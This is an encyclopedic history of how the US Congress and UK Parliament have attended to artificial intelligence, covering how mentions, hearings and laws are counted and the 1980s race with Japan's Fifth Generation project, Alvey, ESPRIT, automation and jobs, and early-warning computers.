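# Legislative Attention to Artificial Intelligence from the 1980s to 2026

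## What legislative attention is and how it has been counted

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field of computing that builds machines for tasks that normally take human intelligence, such as recognising speech, translating text or making plans. Members of the US Congress and the UK Parliament began discussing it in the early 1980s, largely as a race with Japan. They mostly stopped using the term in the 1990s and returned to it around 2016. They have given it far more time since the chatbot ChatGPT was released in November 2022, including some on whether people could lose control of the most capable systems.

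Legislative attention is the time and formal activity that a legislature gives a subject through speeches, questions, hearings, inquiries, reports, bills, laws and budgets. These forms take very different amounts of work. A member who mentions AI in a list of fashionable technologies has given it some attention, and so has a parliament that spends three years on a statute. Many published figures count the forms that take little work, so it helps to know how much work each form takes before reading the figures.

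### From a mention to a law

A floor speech takes the speaker a few minutes and obliges nobody to do anything. A passing mention in a speech on another subject takes even less effort. Questions to ministers, a regular feature of parliaments on the British model, take the member almost no effort to ask but create a little more work overall, because civil servants have to draft an answer and a minister has to take responsibility for it.

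A hearing is a committee session at which invited witnesses testify and answer members' questions. Committee time is limited, so a hearing on AI takes time that could have gone to another subject. Staff also have to find the witnesses, read their written statements and brief the members. *CoCoHD* (Hiray, Liu and colleagues, 2024) assembled records of 32,697 US congressional hearings held between January 1997 and January 2024, with transcripts averaging more than 33,000 words. Still, a committee can hold a hearing with no intention of legislating, and Hiray and colleagues remark that television and the internet turned hearings into political theatre.

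Parliaments more often use the inquiry, a committee investigation that takes evidence, usually over several months, and ends in a published report. An inquiry occupies the same members and staff for much of a year, and in the UK the government is expected to reply to the findings in writing. A legislature that runs an inquiry into AI has decided that it needs to know more about the subject and is willing to spend time learning.

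The number of bills introduced is a weak sign of what Congress intends to pass, because any member can introduce a bill, and many do so to mark out a position, with no expectation of a vote. According to Stanford University's annual *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025*, members introduced 221 AI-related bills in 2024, up from 171 the year before, and four passed. A committee report is a better sign of intent, since a congressional committee typically writes one when it sends a bill forward. The same researchers counted 136 mentions of AI in committee reports in 2023–24, 84% more than in the previous two-year Congress.

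Passing a statute takes more effort than any other form of legislative attention. In the United States, both chambers must pass identical text and the president must normally sign it, and the floor time it takes cannot be used for other business. Agencies must then enforce the law, companies must comply with it, and a later legislature needs a majority to repeal it. One law is therefore better evidence that legislators cared about a subject than a great many mentions of it. Some laws in the counts are weaker evidence, however. One of the French entries in the 2025 AI Index is a law on broadcasting and online piracy, which refers to AI as a tool that the regulator may use to detect copyright infringement.

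Spending is good evidence of what a government is doing, but not of what its legislators are thinking about. A budget line can be large even if hardly anyone in the chamber talks about it, because legislators often vote for a research agency's whole budget and the agency picks the projects. The AI Index (2026) put US federal spending on AI contracts, grants and similar agreements at about $20.4 billion between 2013 and 2024. Yet the AI Index's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2019* (2019) found few mentions of AI in Congress's proceedings before 2016, so the spending began before Congress discussed AI much.

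The number of times a legislature mentions AI is only loosely related to the number of AI laws it passes. The 2025 AI Index compared each country's mentions of AI from 2016 to 2024 with the laws it had passed. Countries with more mentions had generally passed more laws, but Belgium, Portugal and Russia were exceptions. Portugal and Russia had each passed 20 AI-related laws and Belgium 18, though none of them ranked in the top three for mentions. Spain had the most mentions, at 1,200, but had passed 11 laws. Neither count measures whether legislators were worried about AI, because speeches praising AI are counted the same way as speeches warning against it, and laws subsidising AI the same way as laws restricting it.

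### Booms and winters

AI has gone through several cycles of enthusiasm, and the legislative record only makes sense in light of them. The term "artificial intelligence" comes from a 1950s proposal for a summer school at Dartmouth College. Two decades of optimism followed, until funders cut back in the mid-1970s, starting the first of what the field calls "AI winters". Interest recovered in the 1980s thanks to public money and expert systems, programs that applied rules taken from human specialists to a narrow task. Then sales slumped and investors left. In *Between the Booms*, published in *Communications of the ACM*, the historian Thomas Haigh writes that attendance at AI conferences peaked in 1986 and reached its lowest point around 1999. Newspapers followed a similar course. *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), a study of thirty years of news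 articles, found that coverage fell from 1987, reached its lowest level in 1995 and rose steeply from late 2009. By then neural networks, programs that learn from examples instead of following hand-written rules, had begun to do well with language and images. Conference attendance recovered in the early 2010s, and in late 2022 tools that write text and make pictures on request brought the boom to the general public.

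### The main counts

The 2025 AI Index has the broadest count, which covers mentions of "artificial intelligence", in the local language, in the minutes or proceedings of legislatures in 75 countries and territories. Mentions rose 21.3%, from 1,557 in 2023 to 1,889 in 2024, which was more than nine times the 2016 total. Legislators in 57 of the 75 places mentioned AI at least once in 2024. Spain had the most mentions, with 314, followed by Ireland with 145 and Australia with 123.

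A "mention" here is a session in which the phrase "artificial intelligence" occurs, however often, so a day-long debate on AI counts the same as a single aside. The count therefore cannot exceed the number of sessions. If a chamber sits 150 days a year and the phrase occurs on every one of them, its count is 150, even if members talk about nothing else. For a legislature near that limit, attention can grow quickly while the count stays flat. China's National People's Congress publishes no full proceedings, so the researchers searched only the premier's annual report on the work of the government. The policy chapter of the 2026 edition lists no section on mentions, so 2024 is the latest year in this series.

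The second Stanford series counts the witnesses who testify about AI at US congressional hearings. The AI Index found 5 in 2017, 18 in 2022, 131 in 2023 and 102 in 2025. Its 2026 edition plots 2024 without printing the value, but the other published numbers allow an estimate. The totals by subject add up to 422 witnesses for 2017 to 2025, and the percentages published for each two-year Congress fit head counts of about 23 for 2017–18, 54 for 2019–20 and 32 for 2021–22. Subtracting these and the 102 witnesses of 2025 leaves about 211 for 2023–24. Since 131 of those testified in 2023, the figure for 2024 is roughly 80, give or take ten or so. On this estimate, the number of witnesses fell in 2024 and partly recovered in 2025.

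This measure is harder to inflate than mentions, because a committee has to invite each witness and spend time hearing them. It also shows whom legislators chose to listen to. Witnesses from industry made up 13% of the total in the Congress of 2017–18 and 37% in the one that began in 2025. Over the same period the share from government fell from 35% to 10% and the share from universities from 26% to 15%. The early percentages are based on only about 23 witnesses, three of them from industry, and the latest cover only the first year of that Congress. The AI Index calls industry the largest group, but the "other" category, which includes civil society and nonprofit organisations, is slightly larger at 38%. Even with those reservations the shift is real, since roughly 38 company witnesses testified in 2025 alone. By subject, general AI governance drew the most witnesses over the nine years,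 with 113, followed by national security and defence with 74.

In the University of Helsinki's *Exploring parliamentary AI debates with computational text analysis*, Ajda Pretnar Žagar searched a collection of UK parliamentary speeches from 2015 to July 2022 and found 1,025 that contained "artificial intelligence" or "AI". Four were from 2015, and more than 250 were from 2018.

Serious work and fashion together explain the bulge in 2018, and a keyword search counts speeches prompted by either one equally. The House of Lords, the UK's unelected second chamber, had appointed a committee on AI the year before. Its report came out in April 2018, followed by a £1 billion agreement between government and industry. An inquiry of that kind leads to many speeches, so a keyword search counts one decision to commit substantial effort as dozens of minor ones. AI was also fashionable. Pretnar Žagar describes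 it that year as "almost a catchphrase", and quotes a member who enthused about "machine learning, AI, the internet of things and so on".

The University of Helsinki project also shows how much a count depends on small decisions by the researcher. Speakers often mentioned AI only as an example while talking about something else, so Pretnar Žagar kept only the sentences that named it instead of whole speeches. A program then grouped those sentences into four clusters: healthcare, data protection, Brexit and industry. Pretnar Žagar chose the number of clusters, because the text did not fall into clear groups by itself.

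The project added 501 speeches from 40 sessions to extend its coverage to April 2024, and a new topic appeared, the risks of AI. Pretnar Žagar links it to the AI Safety Summit that the UK government held in November 2023. That may well be right, but some of the new topic could come from a change in sampling. The first sample included any speech that mentioned AI, while the second came from debates with AI in the title, where members are more likely to discuss its risks than when they mention it in a debate on hospitals. For the same reason, the fall from 1,025 speeches to 501 is not evidence that attention to AI declined.

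The last main series counts laws. The AI Index found no AI-related laws in the G20 group of large economies in 2016 and 11 in 2025. Over those ten years, the United States passed the most, 25, followed by South Korea with 17. The AI Index warns that the number of laws doesn't measure their significance, since one major law can matter more than dozens of narrow ones. An omnibus bill with many AI provisions also counts only once.

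### Where the counts mislead

The most common fault in these counts is that they start too late. The 2025 AI Index begins its series on mentions in 2016, the 2026 edition begins its series on witnesses in 2017, and the AI Index (2021) charted mentions in the US, UK and Canadian legislatures from 2011. All of these series start during or just after a long trough in attention, so they are almost certain to rise, and a reader who sees only them will conclude that legislators discovered AI in the late 2010s. They omit the boom of the 1980s and the silence after it, which form the only complete cycle in the record.

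Changes in vocabulary are harder to correct for. Legislators in the 1980s often talked about expert systems, robotics or "fifth generation" computers, a term from a Japanese state programme to build machines that could reason. A search for "artificial intelligence" misses any of those speeches that do not use the phrase. Engineers also kept changing their terms. Haigh notes in *Communications of the ACM* that the rule-based software of the 1980s returned in the 1990s as "business logic", and that IBM did not consider its speech recognition work to be AI at a time when the US military's research agency was funding speech recognition as AI. The drop in mentions after the 1980s therefore reflects both a loss of interest and a change of names, and counting one phrase cannot separate the two.

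Including the abbreviation "AI" in a search can inflate the count for older records, because in farming debates it can also mean artificial insemination or avian influenza. The AI Index (2018) avoided this by leaving the abbreviation out. That works for 1985 but misses mentions in 2018, when members had begun to say "AI" without ever saying the full phrase. Applying either rule to the whole forty-year series therefore distorts the count at one end.

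Counts also differ in what they treat as one unit. Under the 2018 method, researchers counted each comment separately in the UK but counted a whole event once in Congress, so a debate in which ten members brought up artificial intelligence scored ten in the UK and one in Congress. For this reason, the AI Index warned against comparing countries and recommended looking at trends within each.

Archives also differ in how far back they go and what they include. Hansard, the UK's official record of debates, is searchable online back to 1800. For the AI Index count, the online Congressional Record, which covers the floor of the two US chambers, went back only to 1995, and Canada's debates only to 2002. Committee hearings, where much of Congress's work on AI takes place, are recorded separately. Hiray and colleagues note that committees have no duty to publish transcripts, which can take months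 or years to appear. They found no transcripts for 2021 and 2022 from the House committee whose hearings they studied in detail, because it gave priority to video during the pandemic. A count of hearing transcripts would therefore dip in those years regardless of what members discussed.

The most recent year in a series can also be misleading. The 2019 AI Index showed mentions in the UK and Canada falling after a peak in 2018, but it was published before the year ended, so its 2019 data were incomplete. The UK had also dissolved its parliament that November for a general election. The 2021 edition described UK mentions as still rising in 2020, while Canada's had fallen, so the British dip was not the start of a decline. Raw totals also don't account for how much a legislature talked overall, so interest in every topic appears to drop in an election year with fewer sittings.

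Counting methods have also changed between reports. The AI Index's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2022* (2022) covered 25 countries and 55 laws, the 2025 edition covered 116 countries and territories and 204 laws, and the 2026 edition limited its charts to the G20. The 2026 edition also took its data from Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, while the 2025 edition relied on its researchers' own searches of legislative websites for the phrase "artificial intelligence". Since the 2026 figures include one more year, every country's total should have stayed level or risen.

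| Country | AI-related laws 2016–24, AI Index 2025 | AI-related laws 2016–25, AI Index 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 27 | 25 |
| Russia | 20 | 5 |
| South Korea | 13 | 17 |
| United Kingdom | 10 | 6 |
| Italy | 10 | 9 |
| France | 9 | 10 |
| Germany | 4 | 5 |
| Japan | 4 | 10 |
| China | 4 | 1 |

Five of the nine counts fell. Russia, which had been joint second in the world, dropped to a handful of laws, while Japan's count more than doubled. No legislature could have repealed or passed laws at that rate, so below the first place or two, the ranking of countries by AI legislation depends mostly on the definition used. Spending estimates also changed with the definition. The 2025 AI Index put US federal grants for AI at $19.7 billion for 2013 to 2023. The 2026 edition, which had stricter rules on which payments to include, put them at $15.9 billion for a period one year longer.

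### Counting back to 1980

One published count goes back to the first boom. For the 2018 AI Index, analysts at the McKinsey Global Institute, the consulting firm's research arm, searched Hansard for "artificial intelligence" and "machine learning" from 1980 to November 2018. They covered both houses, the Commons' second debating chamber in Westminster Hall, and committees. The results appear in a chart with a scale of up to 300 comments a year, without a table of yearly values, and the text covers the spike after 2016. The US series in the same set starts in 1995, during the AI winter. The UK series is therefore the only one of the three that could show a rise, a fall and a second rise, though the search left out older terms for the field.

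A better long-term count would take more work but no unusual methods. Researchers would search for the terms of each period, including "expert systems" and "fifth generation", and report each term separately to show how one label replaced another. They would divide the hits by the number of speeches or sitting days. They would also have people read a sample. *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* did this for newspapers, paying online workers to rate how relevant each paragraph was to AI and discarding the paragraphs that scored low. This step would remove most uses of the term as a catchphrase and all the irrelevant hits about cattle. Readers could also sort the speeches by what the speaker feared or hoped for, which a keyword search cannot do. For the 1980s, the debates themselves are still more informative than any of these totals.

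## 1980 to 1987: legislators discover AI as a race with Japan

AI came up in Congress well before it became an important issue there. *Congress Isn't Ready for the AI Revolution* (Dugan, 2023), a New York magazine article, dates the first mention in the Congressional Record to 1964, when Senator Hubert Humphrey of Minnesota marvelled at machines that could read, remember and improve their performance. The same words appear in *Senator Humphrey Urges "Economic Revolution" for "Permanent Prosperity" Through Computer Knowledge* (Humphrey, 1964), which he wrote for a lunch at a computer conference in Washington that April, so the Record probably reprinted the speech.

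Humphrey joked that politicians gave only three kinds of speech about computers: awestruck ones, ones that promised an end to drudgery, and gloomy ones ("Goodbye, jobs; hello, bread-lines"). He found some truth in each, and wanted a federal commission on automation and better economic statistics, with computers giving early warning of a recession. He also boasted that the United States was ahead of the Soviet Union in computers, and was sure it would stay ahead. By 1983 legislators saw Japan as the rival and had lost that confidence.

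Britain's first official judgement on AI was commissioned by the Science Research Council, which funded university science. The council had helped create a department of machine intelligence at the University of Edinburgh in the 1960s. By the early 1970s, according to the Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025), the department's staff were at odds over administrative duties and access to computers. The council was also receiving more and more applications for AI work, and its chairman, Brian Flowers, asked the Cambridge mathematician James Lighthill for an outside view. Lighthill's *Artificial Intelligence* (1973) divided the field into practical automation, computer studies of the brain, and a bridge meant to connect them. It was most critical of the bridge, which many AI researchers regarded as the core of their subject. Later writers blamed the report for an AI winter.

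Parliament did not have to vote on any of this, because the council decided its own grants. Lighthill spent two months reading and asking around, then wrote for lay readers "such as Council members". Agar (2020), in *What is science for?*, found that the council had steered the supposedly independent report at the start. The quarrel reached Westminster only in January 1980, when Donald Michie, who had led much of the Edinburgh work, drafted a paper on AI research for the House of Lords science committee, still complaining about Lighthill's haste and lack of qualifications. Funders' attitudes changed soon afterwards. In October 1982 Roger Needham, who had basically agreed with Lighthill in 1973, and Peter Swinnerton-Dyer recommended a "significant upgrading" of staff and facilities at Edinburgh. By then Japan had announced its own programme, and a British committee had recommended a response.

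### The Fifth Generation project

In October 1981 Japan revealed plans for faster and more capable computers, which it pursued through two projects. According to *Supercomputers*, a May 1984 news report in Physics Today, one project had a budget of about $100 million and aimed to build machines 100 to 1,000 times faster than the best American ones. The other, the Fifth Generation project, had about $500 million and aimed to build machines that could reason. Japan's trade ministry, MITI, organised both with six companies, including Fujitsu, Hitachi and Toshiba.

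Engineers numbered computer generations by their components: vacuum tubes, transistors, integrated circuits, and then chips holding very large numbers of circuits. All four generations kept the same basic design, in which a single processor fetched data from a separate memory and worked through it one step at a time. The connection between the processor and the memory limited the computer's speed. The Japanese researchers considered mixing many processors and memory units together to remove that limit. They also wanted the machine to draw conclusions from words, sentences, images and sounds as well as numbers. Edward Feigenbaum, an American champion of expert systems, called the planned machines "knowledge information processing systems".

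Japan had its own reasons for such an ambitious goal. McCarthy (1983) observed in *Review of Feigenbaum and McCorduck* that Japan had overtaken the Soviet Union as the second industrial power, but that many people, including many Japanese, thought it had relied too heavily on imported science. Developing its own kind of computer would answer that criticism.

Much of the alarm outside Japan came from researchers who wanted their own governments to spend more. Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck published *The Fifth Generation* in 1983, and Feigenbaum argued that the United States could beat Japan but lacked the resolve. Michael Dertouzos, who directed the computer laboratory at MIT, described the threat in *Newsweek* as another Pearl Harbor waiting to happen. *Japanese supercomputer technology*, a *Science* article from Los Alamos National Laboratory, concluded that the Japanese projects would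 probably succeed and warned that American economic and military research might come to depend on foreign machines. A panel advising the National Science Foundation (NSF) found "alarming" evidence that American dominance of the supercomputer market could soon end.

The Americans were still far ahead. Their industry had built 85 of the 87 most powerful computers in the non-communist world, according to Physics Today. Fujitsu and Hitachi had new machines with advertised peak speeds of around 500 million calculations a second, but these would be much slower in steady use and did not outclass American models. The warnings were about the following decade, however, so the machines of 1984 could not show whether they were right. The warnings also confused supercomputers, which do arithmetic very quickly and help physicists and weather forecasters, with the Fifth Generation, which was an AI project.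 Politicians who feared Japan often did the same, and this affected what they funded.

### Hearings and money in Congress

In January 1983 George Brown, a California Democrat, introduced the *Information Science and Technology Act of 1983* (Brown, 1983). Its co-sponsors included Don Fuqua, chairman of the House science committee. That April the Senate Committee on Finance, which is responsible for taxes and trade, held a hearing on international competition in advanced technology, recorded in *National Research Council Report on International Competition in Advanced Technology* (Senate Committee on Finance, 1983).

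The House Committee on Science and Technology did the most work. In June, according to its *Computers and their role in energy research*, witnesses from industry, universities and national laboratories spent two days describing their need for large computers. They disagreed about whether federal involvement in developing the machines helped or hindered it. Some of the argument was about industry-wide joint research as a way to keep up with Japan.

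Two weeks later, two other subcommittees held two more days of hearings on research joint ventures, in which competing companies pool some of their research, as the Japanese firms were doing under MITI. The House Committee on Science and Technology published the hearings as *Japanese technological advances and possible United States responses using research joint ventures* (1984), which runs to 476 pages. The subcommittees followed the hearings with a committee report under the same title. The remedy suited Congress because it cost the Treasury very little. In October 1984 Congress passed the National Cooperative Research Act, which reduced the damages that registered ventures could face under antitrust law.

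The House Committee on Science and Technology held the next hearings, published as *Supercomputers*, on 15 and 16 November 1983. Fuqua opened them by declaring "the desire to be number 1" and warning that Japan was threatening the entire American computer industry. The Reagan administration did not share his alarm. George Keyworth, the president's science adviser, told Congress that the government would keep buying supercomputers for its own laboratories and would support prototypes, but would not launch a "crash" programme or override companies' judgement about technologies and markets. Keyworth was more worried about a shortage of trained people. American universities produced only 225 doctorates in computer science and engineering the previous year, companies hired nearly all of them, and the universities were short of about 200 teachers.

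The largest new sum for advanced computing came from the military. In August 1983, three months before Fuqua's hearings, Robert Cooper, the director of the Defense Department's research agency, DARPA, announced that it would spend at least $500 million over five years on university and company research into advanced computers. The plan became the Strategic Computing Initiative. Richard DeLauer, Cooper's superior at the Pentagon, interrupted to say that the field probably needed $3 billion. Cooper's figure came to at least $100 million a year, more than twice the $39.4 million that the NSF requested for computer research in 1985, which covered AI, chip design, theory and much else.

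Congress therefore considered and voted on Strategic Computing mainly as part of the defence budget. Federal agencies requested about $350 million for computer research and training in 1985, nearly double the previous year's amount, and DARPA accounted for almost half of federal spending in the field. Much of DARPA's money went to fast military chips and President Reagan's missile defence plan, which raised different concerns.

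The clearest case of Congress adding money on its own initiative was for scientific computing, which had little to do with AI. The NSF had wanted $47 million in 1985 to give more scientists, including physicists, access to advanced computers for numerical calculation. The White House budget office cut this to $20 million. Congress, partly out of fear of Japanese progress in AI, then added $40 million, for a total of $60 million, ten times the amount available the year before. The NSF's staff had estimated the need at more than $400 million over three years.

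### Britain: from a thin Friday debate to Alvey

British MPs began with information technology, a broader subject than AI, and few attended the debate. Hansard's *Information Technology* (1980) covers the debate, held on Friday 11 July. Michael Marshall, the junior industry minister, hoped that members would avoid wandering "down the bottomless-purse lane". Marshall listed existing support, including £55 million for microelectronics, and spent much of the speech on telephones and satellites. Japan appeared in one sentence, as a wealthy country that had recognised the subject's importance. The opposition speaker who followed compared information technology to the railways of the nineteenth century and regretted that the press would take no interest.

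The next debate came on 27 November 1981. In Hansard's *Information Technology* (1981), Robert Atkins, a Conservative who had sold office machines for IBM and Rank Xerox, regretted that so few members had come and noted that they were almost the same people as in 1980. He made a stronger argument from foreign competition than Marshall had. The United States, West Germany and Japan all exported more information technology than they imported, while Britain had a deficit of about £300 million a year that would triple by 1990 if nobody acted. Atkins wanted the government to back what the Japanese called "sunrise industries", but he did not mention the Fifth Generation, which Japan had announced the month before.

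Within a few months, the industry had persuaded the government to respond by setting up a committee under John Alvey in 1982 to look at joint research in advanced computing. According to Hansard (1983), the industry secretary, Patrick Jenkin, accepted a five-year programme on the government's behalf on 28 April 1983. It covered four areas: software engineering, advanced chips, the "man-machine interface" (making computers easier to use), and "intelligent knowledge-based systems" (the programme's name for expert-system AI). The research would cost about £350 million, of which the state would pay about £200 million. That covered all of the £50 million for university research and half of the £300 million for company research.

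The departments for industry, education and defence had to find the £200 million within their existing budgets. Jenkin said it would "not add to existing allocations" over the government's planning period. Tam Dalyell, a Labour MP, had called out "Window dressing" before Jenkin said this.

Almost nobody objected to the aim. The main dispute was over the rate of subsidy. Alvey's committee had wanted the state to pay 90% of the cost of some company projects, and Jenkin had refused. John Garrett, for Labour, said the refusal would shut out small firms and called it "penny-pinching". Dalyell wanted the programme's managers to have discretion over the rate. John Grant thought the government was giving industry too little while Japan, France, West Germany and the United States gave their companies huge support. The Liberal MP David Penhaligon asked why a company would see a subsidy of half the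 cost as a bargain if it had to share its results with competitors. Jenkin replied that the usual limit was a third, that small firms were queuing to join a European scheme on the same terms, and that laboratories with 90% state funding tended to drift away from what industry needed.

Jenkin's argument was reasonable, but the exchange also shows how competition with Japan gave Conservatives a reason to support a subsidy and Labour a reason to ask for a larger one. The Conservative government believed in leaving industry to the market, yet it was now organising joint research between rival companies. Labour's Bob Cryer asked whether this was an admission of failure. Viscount Cranborne, a Conservative, remarked on how readily his own side had accepted a government role in investment.

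Some members doubted that Britain was behind. Garrett said that Japanese interest in British research had first alerted the government, and that British universities led in these technologies. Kenneth Warren, a Conservative, put the lead at ten years or more and thought the main weakness was in selling products. If they were right, a research programme modelled on Japan's would not address that weakness.

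Jenkin's statement was the most important announcement about British AI funding in the decade, and it does not contain the words "artificial intelligence".

### The Lords and the demonstrators

Nine months later, on 18 January, the Earl of Bessborough asked in the House of Lords what progress the government had made with the programme (Hansard, 1984). He had visited Japan and Silicon Valley, and believed that Britain could not stay out of the competition. He said other peers had told him in the lobby that they were quite alarmed at the prospect of this industrial revolution.

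By then the Alvey managers had announced six demonstration projects, which show what people expected from AI in 1984. ICL, Britain's main computer maker, was to help the social security department explain complicated rules to the public. GEC, with Edinburgh University's AI department, was to build a system that turned designs into finished products. Scicon, a subsidiary of BP, was studying an intelligent alarm system for oil, defence and medicine, which the press had called a "super brain". Plessey wanted a voice-operated word processor. The other two projects concerned mobile information terminals for drivers and businessmen, and machines to replace divers on offshore oil and gas installations. A company led each project, and all had practical aims. Taking part was a reversal for Edinburgh, whose AI researchers Lighthill had criticised a decade earlier.

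Lord (Brian) Flowers, who had commissioned Lighthill's report, gave the most searching speech. He called the programme one of the few bright spots in a dismal economy and "a direct response to the Japanese plans". He then listed its shortcomings. It had copied Japan's interest in knowledge-based systems but largely left out declarative languages, in which a programmer states what is true or wanted and the machine works out the steps. Britain was ahead of Japan in these languages for the moment. The programme had also neglected methods for organising large databases. Defence ministry officials dominated the work on chips and might misjudge what ordinary customers wanted. Flowers thought the country would need to train and employ at least twice as many graduates in the field over the next five years.

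Flowers's largest complaint was that the programme pushed technology out of laboratories without doing enough to create customers for it. He proposed a public fund for longer-term applications that private investors could draw on only if they matched the money. This was a sharper criticism than the argument over 50% and 90% funding, because a programme can fund excellent research at either rate and still produce nothing that anyone buys.

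### ESPRIT

The European Community, the forerunner of the European Union, responded to Japan with its own programme, ESPRIT (the European Strategic Programme for Research and Development in Information Technology). It was to cost £860 million over five years, with the Community and the participants each paying half. Its five areas were microelectronics, software, advanced information processing, office systems and computer-controlled manufacturing. AI fell mostly under advanced information processing, which aimed to build a machine that could reason with the stored knowledge of experts such as doctors.

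The Commons debated ESPRIT on 21 March 1984, three weeks after ministers from the member states had agreed to it. Members could therefore influence the yearly work plans but could not stop the programme. Kenneth Baker, the minister for information technology, apologised and said that events had moved too quickly for an earlier debate (Hansard, 1984). He argued that Europe's companies held only 10% of the world market and less than 40% of their own, and that Japan's project was a challenge other countries had to meet. He added that Alvey was probably the biggest national research programme since the jet engine.

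Dalyell said he wanted to believe in ESPRIT but considered its funding "peanuts", because a handful of Japanese or American companies spent almost as much by themselves. Baker answered that the national programmes came on top of it, including Britain's £350 million and a West German one of £600 million or £700 million, announced the previous week. Dalyell also asked why the government was finding money for ESPRIT when universities were closing science departments. Paddy Ashdown, a Liberal, supported the programme but wanted to know how its annual review would work in practice.

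Baker reported that Japan was spending about £200 million on the Fifth Generation. Two months earlier, Bessborough had given the Lords a figure of $500 million, or about £330 million at the exchange rate Physics Today used. By either estimate, Alvey's £350 million, including company money, was at least as large as the Japanese project, and ESPRIT was more than twice as large. Dalyell's comparison was fair, but it was with the research budgets of whole companies, not with the Fifth Generation.

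Each programme had also begun to give rival countries another reason to spend, whether or not its reasoning machines worked. Baker told the Commons that American companies were organising in response to Japan, and cited the Pentagon's research as a further reason for Europe to act. According to Physics Today, the Japanese and European projects had together alarmed executives and academics in the United States.

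### Checking on the money

Once the programmes were running, legislators asked mostly about administration. In July 1985 the Labour MP Jack Ashley put written questions about Alvey to the minister, Geoffrey Pattie, who replied that the directorate had approved 192 projects and allocated them £133 million of the government's £200 million (Hansard, 1985). By the end of June, more than two years after Jenkin's statement, the projects had spent £10 million.

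A gap between allocation and spending is normal early in a research programme, but this one was to last only five years, and ministers had justified it by the urgency of the race with Japan. Pattie described progress as generally satisfactory but admitted that the Science and Engineering Research Council had trouble paying for the university share of some projects. Seventeen approved projects had waited more than three months for a full offer of funding, nine had waited more than six months and three more than a year. Other projects had funding offers but were held up because the partners had not finished their collaboration agreements. Penhaligon had warned in 1983 that the duty to share results might put companies off, and the unfinished agreements suggest that sharing was at least hard to negotiate.

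The House science committee asked for an outside review of federal supercomputer programmes because they had grown so much in two years. *Supercomputers* (1986), by the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on technology, covered the agencies' plans, their networks and software, and questions about who should manage them. In 1983 the committee had asked whether America would stay number one, but it was now asking how federal agencies ran their computers.

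## The risks legislators raised in the 1980s: jobs, missile defence and expert systems

While the science and industry committees worried about falling behind Japan, other legislators worried about the harm the new machines might do, whether they worked well or only partly. Robots and office computers might take people's jobs, computers might fire weapons before any person had decided to, and expert systems might give bad advice without anyone knowing whom to blame.

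### Robots and office computers

American politicians had been through a scare about machines and jobs before the 1980s. *Broken Promises & Empty Threats* (Garvey, 2018), a history of AI's booms and its critics, traces part of it to Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of the field. In 1958 they predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, and that machines would before long handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind. President Kennedy called technological unemployment the major domestic challenge of the 1960s, and a Labor Department bibliography listed more than 800 publications on automation from 1956 to 1963. Humphrey asked for a federal commission on automation in 1964, and President Johnson set one up that year. It reported in 1966 that weak demand explained unemployment better than machines did.

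By the late 1960s the fear had faded. Garvey attributes this to AI researchers making promises they could not keep. That is probably only part of the reason, since American unemployment also stayed below 4% from 1966 to 1969, and few people worry about robots when employers are short of workers.

The second scare came during a recession, with unemployment reaching 10.8% at the end of 1982. In June of that year a House science subcommittee chaired by Al Gore, then a young congressman from Tennessee, held two days of hearings on robotics, and in May 1983 a subcommittee on small business held a hearing on robots, computers and the workforce. This time the machines were already in use, with robots welding and painting cars in Detroit, although Japan had several times as many. Members were in an awkward position, because catching up with Japan meant buying more of the machines that were expected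 to put their constituents out of work.

Most of the job estimates came from outside Congress. The Upjohn Institute, a labour research centre in Michigan, estimated in 1983 that robots would eliminate between 100,000 and 200,000 American jobs by 1990 and create between 32,000 and 64,000. Even the highest estimate of losses was only about 1% of manufacturing employment. The institute expected 50,000 to 100,000 robots by 1990, but the country had only about 40,000.

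Congress also had its own source of technical advice, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which it had created in 1972 so that members would not have to depend on government agencies and lobbyists. A board of six senators and six representatives, half from each party, oversaw OTA until Congress closed it in 1995. Committees asked for studies, and OTA's staff wrote them with panels of outside experts. The studies usually set out several options, with the likely consequences of each, and left the choice to members.

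OTA's *Computerized Manufacturing Automation*, published in April 1984, covered robots, computer-aided design and factories in which computers link the machines. OTA did not expect these technologies to raise national unemployment much during the 1980s, but it expected trouble in some places, especially the metalworking regions around the Great Lakes and in the mid-Atlantic states, where a laid-off machine operator might find no similar job within driving distance. It also expected demand to shift from operators and labourers towards engineers and technicians. The options for Congress included leaving the matter to the market, promoting the technology, helping the workers, or doing both of the last two.

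The office study, *Automation of America's Offices*, followed in December 1985. For decades, office work had absorbed people leaving farms and factories, but OTA thought its growth would slow and might stop in the 1990s. Most clerical workers were women, so they would bear most of the effect. OTA was also concerned about the quality of the remaining jobs, including employers' use of electronic monitoring to count keystrokes or time telephone calls. Its 1987 report on the practice estimated that about six million workers were monitored.

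AI had a small part in all this, since the welding robots of 1984 repeated programmed movements and word processors did not reason. OTA dealt with AI most directly in *Information Technology R&D* (February 1985), where it was one of four case studies, alongside computer architecture, fibre optics and software engineering. The report was mainly about research funding and trained people, which had also come up in the hearings on Japan.

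Robots could account for only a small share of the jobs Americans lost in the early 1980s. *Technology and Structural Unemployment*, a 1986 OTA study, reported that 11.5 million workers had lost jobs between 1979 and 1984 because plants closed or moved, output shrank or productivity rose. Imports and the recession were obvious causes. The Job Training Partnership Act of 1982 paid for retraining, and a 1988 law made large employers give 60 days' notice of plant closings and mass layoffs. Both laws covered workers whatever had cost them their jobs, which was sensible, because a laid-off steelworker needs the same help whether the cause was robots or imports.

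### Who decides to fire

In March 1983, President Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), soon nicknamed "Star Wars", a research programme for a partly space-based shield against Soviet nuclear missiles. The best time to hit a missile is the boost phase, the five minutes or so when its engines are burning. After that, each missile can release as many as ten warheads along with large numbers of decoys, and the defence may face 20,000 targets instead of a couple of thousand. To hit missiles in the boost phase, weapons would have to start firing within seconds of a launch, leaving almost no time to wake and brief the president.

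Senators had recent reasons to distrust warning computers. In November 1979 data from a training exercise entered the live system of the North American air defence command, and the displays showed a mass Soviet attack. In June 1980 a faulty chip produced two more false alarms, and bomber crews started their engines. Each time, officers checked the satellites and radars directly, found no attack and stood the forces down. Senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater investigated and reported to the Senate Armed Services Committee in October 1980. A boost-phase defence would leave much less time for officers to check a warning.

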